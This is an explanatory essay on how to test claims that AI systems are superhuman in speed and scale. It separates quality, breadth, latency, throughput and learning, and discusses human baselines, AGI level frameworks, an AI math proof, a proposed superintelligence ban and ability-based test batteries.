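# How to Test a Claim of Superhuman Speed and Scale Across Knowledge Domains

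## What the claim can mean

In artificial intelligence, "superhuman" describes a system that does better than people at something. It used to refer to narrow abilities. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could only play chess. Current AI systems write code, answer medical questions and prove theorems with the same underlying program, and the people who build, regulate or fear them often say that they work, or soon will, at superhuman speed and scale. This claim usually doesn't specify which people the system is compared with, on which tasks, or what counts as speed. Specifying these details turns the claim into several separate statements, and a system can meet some of them without meeting all.

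A recent case from mathematics fits the phrase "superhuman speed and scale" about as well as any. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For roughly 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow can break down under them, with speeds that grow without bound in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a proof that the flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof some 88 hours after the first agents started. (A *model* is a program produced by training on large amounts of data. An *agent* is a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as web search or code execution.) A second model took another 17 hours to translate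 the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

Parts of the claim plainly hold here. Nobody had proved this before, so on this one problem the system's answer beat anything people had produced. The scale is also out of human reach, since no university could put 10,000 mathematicians on one question for four days. The agents wrote about 130 billion *tokens*, the units of text a language model reads and writes, which are on average a little shorter than an English word. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

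Speed is harder to judge. The 88 hours can't be compared directly with the 90 years, because nobody worked on the problem for 90 years without a break, and some of the human work was done before the 88 hours began. Scientific American describes how two mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, saw that the outside-force term, which most experts leave out of the equations, might be enough to break them. The fluid in OpenAI's result also breaks down under an outside force, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI also had a hint, because it began the effort after hearing rumors that two Millennium problems had been solved.

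The closest thing to a human timing is for a simpler problem, the Euler equations, which leave out friction. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had started on the outside-force approach about a year earlier with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, a rival AI company, and they reached a breakdown proof for Euler in August. Nearly 100 of OpenAI's agents reached an Euler result in about 50 hours. This is still a poor comparison of speed, because the two groups solved different versions of the problem (with and without an outside force) and the human pair had help from language models.

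The run provides very little evidence about breadth. OpenAI aimed its agents at every open Millennium problem and a few others, and reports two solutions, both about fluids. It moved agents off the other problems once the Euler result came in, so the run wasn't a fair test of whether they could solve those. The run provides no evidence about learning, because OpenAI swapped in a further-trained version of the model partway through and gives no figure for how much experience the training took. Staff also steered the work by giving different versions of the question to different groups of agents and later passing the most useful ideas between groups, so the 88 hours is the time software and people took together.

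### Five quantities

The claim can involve five quantities. *Quality* is how good the answers are, for instance the share that expert graders accept. *Breadth* is the number of domains, meaning fields of knowledge or kinds of mental ability, in which quality reaches a stated level. *Latency* is the time from setting a task to receiving the finished answer. *Parallel work* is how many copies of the system run at once, and it largely determines *throughput*, the total work all copies finish per unit of time. *Speed of learning* is how quickly the system picks up something new, and a fair comparison is based on learning efficiency, which is how much skill a learner gains per unit of experience, given what it knew at the start.

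Suppose a system called Alder answers clients' written questions in ten professional fields. The *human baseline* is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Here, the group is a firm of 50 specialists, five in each field, who work eight-hour days.

| Quantity | Alder | Specialists | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality: contract-law answers that graders accept | 90% | 80% | Alder |
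| Breadth: fields, out of ten, at specialist level | 6 | 1 for one person, 10 for the firm | Depends on the comparison |
| Latency: time to one finished answer | 3 hours | 1 hour | Specialists |
| Throughput: answers per day | 16,000 (2,000 copies) | 400 (50 people) | Alder |
| Learning: worked examples needed to master a new tax form | 500 | 10 | Specialists |

Alder's makers could truthfully say that it works at 40 times human speed if they meant throughput, but a client with one question would still wait three times as long as before. Each copy takes three hours per answer and runs around the clock, so it finishes eight answers a day. A specialist takes one hour per answer and also finishes eight a day. The 40-fold lead comes entirely from having 2,000 copies against 50 specialists, and a firm could close it by hiring 1,950 more. That may be far too expensive, in which case the makers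 should say that Alder's real advantage is cost.

In the breadth row, Alder is far ahead of any one person but well behind the firm. Both comparisons are legitimate, and the word "human" alone doesn't specify which one a claim uses.

### Where the idea comes from

Speed was part of the idea of general AI from the start. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to Mark Gubrud's paper on arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Gubrud used the term for machines that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace human intelligence in almost any part of an industrial or military operation. He added that people could copy such machines without giving each one a 20-year education, that they could network "armies"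 of copies, and that electronic components pass signals a million times faster than neurons. Within a few paragraphs, he covers speed, parallel work and something close to quality without separating them.

"Complexity and speed" is a flawed test because both describe the brain as hardware. A signal that travels a million times faster doesn't produce an answer a million times sooner. Alder, for example, takes three hours to answer even though it runs on the same fast electronics as any other computer.

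Later definitions often leave out speed. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, quotes this phrase alongside Gubrud's in its overview *AGI*. Outperforming humans could mean doing the work better, sooner or for less money.

Other writers had noticed that these things can vary separately. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, allowed that someone might build a human-equivalent mind that was "literally slow" because its hardware was weak. Carl Shulman (2011) pointed out that more computing power could either make AIs run faster, which reduces latency, or run more copies of them, which increases parallel work.

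The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the fullest classification of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki summarizes his three definitions. A *speed superintelligence* can do what a typical human mind can do, "but much faster" (Pablo, *Speed superintelligence*). A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose overall performance "across many very general domains" far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system (Leo and Pablo, *Collective superintelligence*). A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent" (Pablo and Leo, *Quality superintelligence*).

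Under these definitions, ten thousand agents aren't a collective superintelligence just because there are many of them. The test is performance across many domains, and the Navier–Stokes agents worked in one. Vinge's slow mind can't count as a quality superintelligence, however clever it is, because it fails the speed condition.

Success in one form doesn't guarantee success in the others. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one would. Adding minds helps when the task divides into parts, and even then communication between the parts takes time. Bostrom explains quality by the gap between people and other animals. Running a chimpanzee's brain a hundred times faster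 would presumably speed up its thoughts without making them any more like a human's.

The distinctions between Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence matter for a measurement because it concerns a particular system on a particular date. A fast mind that would need five years to design a deeper one does not have the deeper one yet. Bostrom distinguishes the *direct reach* of a superintelligence, the tasks it can do as it stands, from its *indirect reach*, which includes whatever it could do after building something better. He argues that each form could eventually produce the other two, so all three have the same indirect reach. If he is right, the distinctions matter less in the long run.

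Bostrom's three forms cover quality, latency and parallel work. He includes breadth only as a condition in his definitions, and he has no separate form for learning. A test needs to measure breadth and learning separately, because a system like Alder can fall short on either while leading on other measures.

### Recent claims

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put more numbers on the idea than most. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes a future "powerful AI" that runs as millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at "roughly 10–100x human speed". He states the number of copies separately from the speed of each, sets a standard for quality (smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields), and warns that the physical world may slow the system down. But he doesn't specify the task or the group of people used for the speed comparison.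 Later in the essay, he describes AI systems operating "hundreds of times faster" than humans, and in the same sentence has them taking ten cognitive actions for every one a human takes. A job that fills a 40-hour week would take four hours at 10 times human speed, 24 minutes at 100 times, and eight minutes at 300 times. Fortune's (2026) summary of the essay replaced the speed figures with a description of millions of instances "each operating at superhuman speed".

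Officials tend to use "speed" and "scale" without numbers. In June 2026 the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), from an alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI "accelerates the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats". Speed there might mean the time from the discovery of a software flaw to the first attack on it, or the time an intruder needs once inside a network. Scale might mean more victims or more attackers. The warning could well be true on every reading, but a defender would prepare differently for each. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) similarly suggests that AI may give defence greater "speed, scale, and consistency" than human effort alone has allowed, which provides a loose baseline.

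Campaigners for limits on AI use similar language. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* asks readers to picture many AGIs "running at 100 times human speed", and defines superintelligence as a system that far outdoes people in "generality, quality, speed, and/or other measures". The "and/or" suggests that a lead in one of these might be enough. The same chapter sensibly argues that there is no "human level" because people differ so much at any given kind of mental work. For the same reason, there is no single human speed to multiply by 100.

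Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a more testable claim in an October 2026 speech to the International Monetary Fund. He said that Anthropic's researchers now produce "almost 10 times the amount of code" they did in the company's first four years (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*). This claim has a unit and a human comparison. It describes the throughput of people working with AI, and leaves open whether the figure is per person and whether the code is good.

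Some of these words may soon have legal or political consequences. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each step up. To set such a limit, the companies would have to specify what quantity it applies to. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of AI companies, one supporter writes that the leading laboratories are very close to AI that can exceed the best people on "almost every metric of intelligence", but does not name the metrics.

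### Before anyone starts a clock

*Training* is the process that builds a model's abilities from data, and *use* is everything that happens after someone sets it a task. Latency covers only use, so the comparison is fair only if the human figure leaves out schooling too. For example, it would exclude the almost 40 years that Clark said he had needed to build the experience to give his speech. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The *harness* is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and instructions, and it can change a score considerably. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind want evaluators to test the whole system, including the harness, because that is what people will actually use. They acknowledge that this is awkward, a bit like deciding that a person has become more intelligent after being handed a calculator.

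They also leave response speed off their list of mental abilities because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they ask evaluators to measure it on every kind of task. That seems the right approach. A slow answer may come from a poor method or a busy data centre, and the user can't tell which.

Anyone testing the claim has to first specify the people and the system to be compared, since every later ratio includes a human figure. The next step is to choose the domains, and tests of human mental abilities offer one ready-made list. The tester then needs a rule for combining results from many domains, because a speed means little until it is clear how good the answers are. Measurements of latency and throughput make sense only after that. The number of copies and their cost come next, followed by learning efficiency, for which the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 provides a worked comparison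 with people. The final steps are to check the result for errors such as leaked test questions and to decide how much of the original claim it supports.

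## Choosing the human standard and the system to be tested

For most mental work, whether a system counts as superhuman depends on whom it is compared with. A typical adult is a low bar in any specialist subject. Software that drafts better wills than a typical adult may still be useless, because typical adults pay a solicitor to do it. An employer choosing between hiring someone and buying software would compare the software with a skilled worker. The best expert in a field is the right comparison when one excellent answer is worth more than many decent ones, as with an open problem in mathematics. Members of a team can divide the work and catch each other's mistakes, though comparing teams with teams raises problems of scale. An institution such as a hospital or a tax authority also has records, equipment and procedures, and can do things that none of its staff could do alone.

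Published definitions use different human standards. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to have mental abilities at least as broad and strong as those of a "well-educated adult". Amodei's standard is a Nobel Prize winner. METR reports the common definition as "human-level capabilities" across the vast majority of cognitive tasks, which doesn't specify which humans to compare against. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a US high-school diploma. They want to cover the full range of human ability, but their tests also involve knowledge that people usually acquire through schooling.

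### The Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI*, published in 2023 by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is the best-known attempt to turn "human-level" into a scale. It rates a system separately on performance and generality. The examples below come from the paper.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Computing with people in the loop |
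| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
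| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | Not yet achieved |

A system at the 90th percentile does at least as well as 90% of the comparison group. That group changes from unskilled people to skilled adults to everyone as the levels in the table rise. "Skilled" is also a broad term. For writing in English, Morris and colleagues count every literate, fluent adult as skilled, so an "Expert" writer on this scale could be worse than most journalists.

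The partial copy of the table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) shows Deep Blue at only level 4, even though it beat the world chess champion. This seems fair because its one-point win in the 1997 match is weak evidence that it could outplay everyone.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, note that general systems of about 2024 reached only the "Emerging" level on this account, a rating that is now two years old. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that they also object to the generality axis because it has only two values, narrow and general. They propose five levels instead, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. A finer scale suits claims about knowledge domains better. Alder, the invented system that answers clients' questions, reaches specialist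 level in six of ten professional fields, and neither "narrow" nor "general" describes that well.

### Better than everyone

Level 5 requires a system to outperform all humans, and no sample of people can show that. Suppose a machine beats all 1,000 randomly chosen adults on an exam. Let *p* be the share of all adults who would beat the machine. The chance that a random 1,000 includes none of them is (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. So at the usual 95% confidence, up to 0.3% of adults could still beat the machine. In a country with 100 million adults, that is 300,000 people. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so it shrinks as the sample grows but never reaches zero.

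The highest score in the sample is a poor standard, because it depends on one person and tends to rise as the tester recruits more people. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 people will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9 (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread). A machine 3 standard deviations above the mean would probably beat everyone in the sample of 100 but probably lose to someone in the sample of 1,000.

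Burnell and colleagues therefore set their top standard at the 99th percentile, which a system has to reach in each of their ten mental faculties. They describe the sample maximum as a somewhat stronger test but say that its uncertainty is difficult to quantify. (A figure caption in the same paper still uses the maximum.)

The 99th percentile is easier to estimate because it doesn't depend on a single person. In a sample of 1,000, about ten people should score above the true 99th percentile, and we can say with at least 95% confidence that the true value lies between the 4th-best and 18th-best scores. With only 100 people, there is a 37% chance that nobody scores above it, in which case the sample provides no upper limit. A sample needs about 300 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one person above it. Even with a large and representative sample, Burnell and colleagues would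 want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions from a system that reached the 99th percentile everywhere, because the sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability.

A tester doesn't need a sample of people when competition or publication has already revealed the best performers in the whole population. Chess ratings and the world championship show who the best players are, so a program that repeatedly beats them is better than everyone in any ordinary sense. The Navier–Stokes problem was similar, since mathematicians would have heard if someone had solved it. Nobody has identified the best people at answering tax questions in this way, so a test of that skill needs a sample.

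### Collecting a baseline

Where a sample is necessary, Burnell and colleagues want people to do the same tasks as the machine under the same conditions, with the same instructions, worked examples (if any), answer format and access to outside tools. They don't set rules for pay, time limits or practice, so testers have to choose these and should report their choices.

Recruitment matters most. For a general sample, people who volunteer for studies may differ from people who don't. For specialists, the tester needs an entry rule that someone else could apply, such as a licence and five years in practice. A loose rule lets in weaker candidates and makes the machine look better.

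A tester who wants to measure both quality and speed has to consider how the human participants are paid. A flat fee per task rewards people for finishing quickly, while a bonus for each correct answer gives them a reason to check their work, which probably makes them slower.

Time limits should match the work the claim is about. If a job normally takes an afternoon, a test with a 20-minute limit mostly measures how well people guess.

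Practice is probably the hardest condition to equalize. A language model has typically read many textbooks and old exam papers, while a person may arrive at the test unprepared. Giving people a few practice questions at least keeps them from losing marks by misreading the format.

The person and the machine should get the same number of attempts. Suppose a person has a 60% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. With three attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. Comparing the machine's best of three attempts with a person's only attempt would therefore favor the machine even if both were equally likely to succeed on each attempt.

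### One score, several verdicts

Results on GPQA, a set of 448 hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, show how much recruitment matters. Rein and colleagues (2023) found that people who had a PhD in the relevant field, or were working towards one, answered 65% correctly. Skilled and highly educated people from other fields scored only 34%, even though they could use the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. The best version of GPT-4 that the team tried scored 39%, which was above the people from other fields but far below the experts.

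The gap is wider in an invented case. Alder scores 82 on a 100-question tax law exam, and everyone in the comparison, including Alder, can search the web.

| Comparison group | Their scores | Alder's 82 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 adults with an upper secondary education | Median 40, highest 79 | Better than all 1,000 |
| 200 tax specialists | Median 82 | Average |
| The best of those specialists | 96 | Well behind |
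| Three specialists who agree on each answer | 90 | Behind |
| A tax firm with its own records and reviewers | 98 | Well behind |

Alder's makers could truthfully advertise that it beat 100% of the adults in a sample of 1,000. But if one adult in 2,000 is a tax specialist, the sample has about a 61% chance of including none. A country of 100 million adults would have 50,000 tax specialists, and about half of them would do at least as well as Alder.

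This score rates very differently under Google DeepMind's two frameworks. Alder is above the 99th percentile of the general sample from the 2026 paper, but only Competent on the Levels of AGI if the "skilled adults" are tax specialists. Specialists seem the better standard for a claim about a knowledge domain, because they are the people a client would otherwise ask. A broad sample makes more sense for abilities that nearly everyone uses, such as attention or memory.

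### Model or system

The tester also has to decide which system to test. It could be the bare model, given only the question, or the model with tools such as web search. It could also be the whole system that a customer would use, which may include several models, stored instructions and a step that checks the answers.

Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, partly because that is what people will use. They also expect the model to become increasingly hard to isolate, since companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may not separate cleanly. They add that the human brain has specialized parts too, so having modules doesn't set machines apart.

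They concede that tools can make a model look more intelligent and can also change what a test measures. If the system can search the internet during a test of memory for historical events, the test measures searching instead. At a minimum, they require that people in the baseline get the same tools as the machine.

Suppose Alder would have scored 70 on the tax exam without web access, and the typical specialist 71. Comparing Alder with web access (82) to specialists without it (71) would give Alder an 11-point lead. That lead comes entirely from web access, because the two tie at 82 when both have it and Alder is a point behind when neither does.

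Testing the bare model still makes sense for a researcher who wants to know whether a new round of training helped. The harness has to stay fixed, because changing it can change the score a lot, as results on ARC-AGI-3 show. For a claim about what a product can do, it is better to test the whole system, and the report should include the version, the tools, any limit on computing, and whether staff helped, as they did in the Navier–Stokes run.

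### Are people the right standard at all?

Some researchers would rather stop measuring AI against people. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that people aren't general and so can't serve as the model for general intelligence. In their view, evolution specialized humans for survival in the physical world, and people feel general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only relative to other people, since an ordinary modern computer can run a program that plays far better.

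Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. They argue that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, which makes it "extremely general". Goldfeder and colleagues answer that time, memory and attention are always limited, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both points can be true, because Hassabis is describing what a brain could do without those limits. A test measures what someone does by the end of the session, so the limits matter more here.

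They propose *superhuman adaptable intelligence* as an alternative. A system has it if it can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly the system acquires new skills, because they think a checklist of skills would never be complete. They also expect specialists to beat generalists when resources are limited, so they don't think an AI that predicts protein structures should also have to do laundry.

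Speed of learning belongs in the test, but the proposal still needs a human standard. Its definition includes the words "exceed humans", so someone has to decide which humans. A tester also has to decide when the system has learned a task well enough to stop timing it, and the obvious threshold is some level of human performance. The endless list of skills is still a problem too, because nobody can check that a system can learn *any* task humans can do. The proposal also doesn't define what makes a task useful.

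Goldfeder and colleagues accept that human performance can be a useful reference point early in development. Burnell and colleagues also call human capabilities a "key reference point" but don't treat them as a limit. They note that machines already have abilities people lack, such as sensing distance with laser light, and plan to work out how to add these to their framework. A tester can measure such abilities without a human baseline, but calling them superhuman then adds very little information.

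The critics are right that percentiles stop being informative once a system outscores everyone in the sample. Two systems could both outscore all 1,000 adults even if one makes ten times as many mistakes as the other. Reporting the raw score next to the percentile fixes this.

### A definition with prison terms attached

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had set rules. It has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it is unlikely to pass.

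The definition of superintelligence varies between accounts of Sanders and Casar's bill to ban it. Their September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The press release from Sanders' office that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the text of the bill, which was introduced on September 23, covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.

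None of these versions specifies which people to compare the system with. Suppose a court took Alder's ten professional fields as the list of domains. Alder would beat typical adults in all ten, so by that standard it would be an illegal superintelligence under every version. It reaches specialists' level in six fields, which is enough if the law requires it to "match" people in most domains but may not be enough if it has to beat them. If the standard is the best expert in each field, Alder might win in none and be legal. This ambiguity is serious because people who break the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

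The summary's version is also close to what others call AGI. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), "superintelligence" generally means AI that surpasses AGI, which would equal human reasoning. Another Senate bill, reproduced on congress.wiki, defines AGI as systems with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". The same system could therefore be AGI under one bill and superintelligence under the other.

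Another branch of the Sanders–Casar definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary gives overthrowing the US government as an example, so the human standard here is an institution. That standard is clearer than "human cognitive performance", but nobody can test a system against it directly.

The bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" characteristics. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, according to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a Reason article critical of the bill. Testing for this requires a baseline for the speed of research without AI and a threshold for "greatly". The article cites a METR estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI's use in research, and notes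 that people could disagree about whether a doubling counts. It adds that the sponsors said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which would put existing systems under the ban.

A measurable version of the main definition would name a comparison group, a list of domains, the number of domains that count as "most" and the score required in each. It might cover any system that scores above the 99th percentile of licensed specialists in at least eight of ten listed fields, with the same tools and time limits for the specialists and the system. A laboratory could then test whether a system met the definition, even if legislators disagreed about where to set the threshold.

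The part of the proposal on the temporary pause already has a numerical threshold. Stan reports that the section-by-section summary defines advanced AI as systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. A company can check this from its own records without testing anyone. But the threshold measures training computation, and a more efficient method could produce an equally capable system with less.

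## Tests built on human mental abilities

After choosing the people and the system to compare, a tester needs a list of things to test. Psychology offers one, because psychologists have spent more than a century working out which mental abilities people have and how those abilities relate. Two recent attempts to measure progress towards AGI use that work. *A Definition of AGI* adopts an existing theory of human intelligence and many of its tests. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew up their own list from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science.

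### Where maps of human ability come from

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman found that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. Mental tests show the same pattern. People with large vocabularies are usually better than average at visual puzzles, although the two skills seem to have little in common. The relationship is stronger between similar tests, such as vocabulary and general knowledge.

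Psychologists measure these relationships with correlations. A correlation of 0 means that two sets of scores are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. *Factor analysis* is a statistical method that explains many correlations with a small number of underlying quantities, or *factors*. Suppose vocabulary and general knowledge correlate at 0.61, visual puzzles and number series also correlate at 0.61, and any test from the first pair correlates with any test from the second at 0.36. A simple model fits these numbers:

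score = 0.6 × general factor + 0.5 × group factor + a part specific to the test

Each pair of tests has its own group factor. If the scores and factors are standardized and the factors are uncorrelated, two tests in the same pair should correlate at 0.6² + 0.5² = 0.61. Tests from different pairs share only the general factor, so they should correlate at 0.6² = 0.36. A psychologist starts with the correlations, estimates the weights from them, and then has to decide what the factors are. Here the group factors look like acquired knowledge and reasoning, but those names are an interpretation, and the arithmetic doesn't show that the brain has a separate part for either.

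The *Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory* is the best-known classification of human mental abilities. Raymond Cattell distinguished the ability to solve new problems from the knowledge people pick up through experience, and his student John Horn added more abilities. In 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test results, which arranged abilities in three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as memory span and reading speed. The middle layer groups these into broad abilities, such as visual processing, and the top layer is general intelligence.

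Kevin McGrew, who merged Carroll's scheme with Cattell and Horn's, co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*. The paper calls the merged theory the "most empirically validated model" of human intelligence and notes that almost all major clinical intelligence tests moved towards it in the late 1990s and 2000s. Some psychologists are less convinced, and one long-running dispute is about how much the middle layer explains beyond the general factor. This matters here because the paper takes its ten abilities from that layer.

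### Ten abilities at ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* scores a system from 0% to 100%, where 100% means it is an AGI. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 percentage points. The table shows one pass mark from each ability and the paper's scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability | Example of a pass mark | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | The top grade on US Advanced Placement exams in two sciences | 8% | 9% |
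| Reading and writing | 4 out of 6 on essays from a graduate admissions test | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Over 90% on a set of algebra problems | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 90th percentile on pattern puzzles | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Correct answers to basic questions about a full-length movie | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall of a phone number after 48 hours' worth of other experience | 0% | 0% |
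| Long-term memory retrieval | Under 5% invented answers to factual questions, without web access | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Over 80% on a test of reading clock faces | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcripts of noisy speech with under 12.69% of words wrong | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | The average well-educated adult's reaction time | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability divides into smaller parts, most worth one or two points. A system usually gets all the points for a part or none, which can hide progress. Visual perception, for instance, has five tasks, including captioning images and spotting physically impossible videos. A system gets two points if it can do one to four of these tasks, and four points if it can do all five.

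The paper provides sample questions and pass marks rather than a finished exam. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time, so two graders may reach different totals. Meeting some of the pass marks is enough to earn the points, while others are only a minimum. Graders should reword questions or write similar new ones, in case the developer has trained the model on the published tests.

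The human standard varies between parts of the test. For speed, a system only has to match the average well-educated adult. For pattern puzzles, it gets no marks below the median of a human population, half marks from there to the 90th percentile, and full marks above that. About nine in ten people would therefore miss full marks on the puzzles alone. The top grade on an Advanced Placement exam often corresponds to about the 80th percentile of the students who take it, who are already a selected group. Hardly anyone would score 100%, even though the definition only asks for a match with a "well-educated adult". The paper acknowledges that a full score represents someone "highly proficient" across every tested area, but it doesn't report a total for any actual person. It's therefore hard to say whether GPT-5's 57% is below a typical graduate's score, or by how much.

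The 30-point rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is easier to interpret. Ten of those points come from sight and hearing, where the paper gives GPT-4 no points. Mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning account for another 13. GPT-5 still got no points for reasoning about shapes and diagrams, or for a card-sorting task in which the rule changes without warning. Its scores for long-term memory and speed didn't improve.

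In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores for only these two models. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the 57% is for a year-old model. The paper said in October 2025 that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, but the project has not published a newer score to test that prediction.

### The zero for long-term memory

A language model finishes its training before anyone uses it. During a conversation it works from the text in its *context window*, the amount it can take in at once, and a new conversation normally starts with an empty one. The paper's storage tests target this weakness. The tester presents information in one session and asks for it in a new one, after 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experience, with outside tools switched off. The information might be a made-up cipher, a 3,000-word story or a user's new weight, which the system should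 later use to calculate the user's body mass index without a reminder. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on these tests.

Developers have ways around the problem, so users may not notice it. *A Definition of AGI* uses the term "capability contortions" for using strong abilities to compensate for weak ones. One example is putting a whole project's documents into the context window, which uses working memory in place of long-term storage. According to the paper, this is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails on work that needs weeks of accumulated context. Another is using web search to compensate for unreliable recall. Search can correct a false date, but it doesn't give the system a memory of its past interactions with a user.

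Suppose a client's correspondence with Alder comes to 50,000 tokens a week, and Alder's context window holds one million. Alder can reread the full history at the start of every session for 20 weeks, though it has more text to process each time. After that it has to leave something out. A specialist who has dealt with the client throughout doesn't have to reread the whole history before each session.

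Still, an effective workaround is a real capability from the client's point of view. People with poor memories can do demanding jobs if they keep good notes. The zero seems a fair measure of what the model itself retains, but it could be misleading about a product that keeps well-organised notes on each client. Burnell and colleagues would count the notes, since they judge memory by how well the whole system keeps track of information, whatever the mechanism. The same product could therefore score zero for long-term storage under one framework and fairly well for memory under the other.

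### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties, eight of them basic. The basic ones are perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, *metacognition* and *executive functions*. Metacognition covers what a system knows about its own thinking, including how likely its answers are to be right. Executive functions keep behaviour directed at a goal through planning, holding back habitual responses and switching between tasks. The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that each draw on several of the basic eight. Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

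Burnell and colleagues propose a three-stage protocol. In the first stage, the system does a wide range of tasks for each faculty. Each task should isolate one ability, so that a low score identifies a specific weakness. Tasks should range from easy to very hard for people, because some tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines. They should also vary in format, since a system that does well on multiple-choice questions may do badly when it has to write its own answer. Testers should keep the questions private, or *held out*, because a model's correct answers prove very little if it saw them in training. An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results.

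In the second stage, the sample of adults does the same tasks. In the third, the tester calculates what percentage of the sample the system outscores on each faculty. This produces a *cognitive profile*, which is ten separate scores with no total. Alder might outscore 97% of people on memory, 85% on reasoning and 20% on learning. Burnell and colleagues would call the 20% a significant weakness and expect it to cause trouble in at least some real-world settings, whatever the other scores were.

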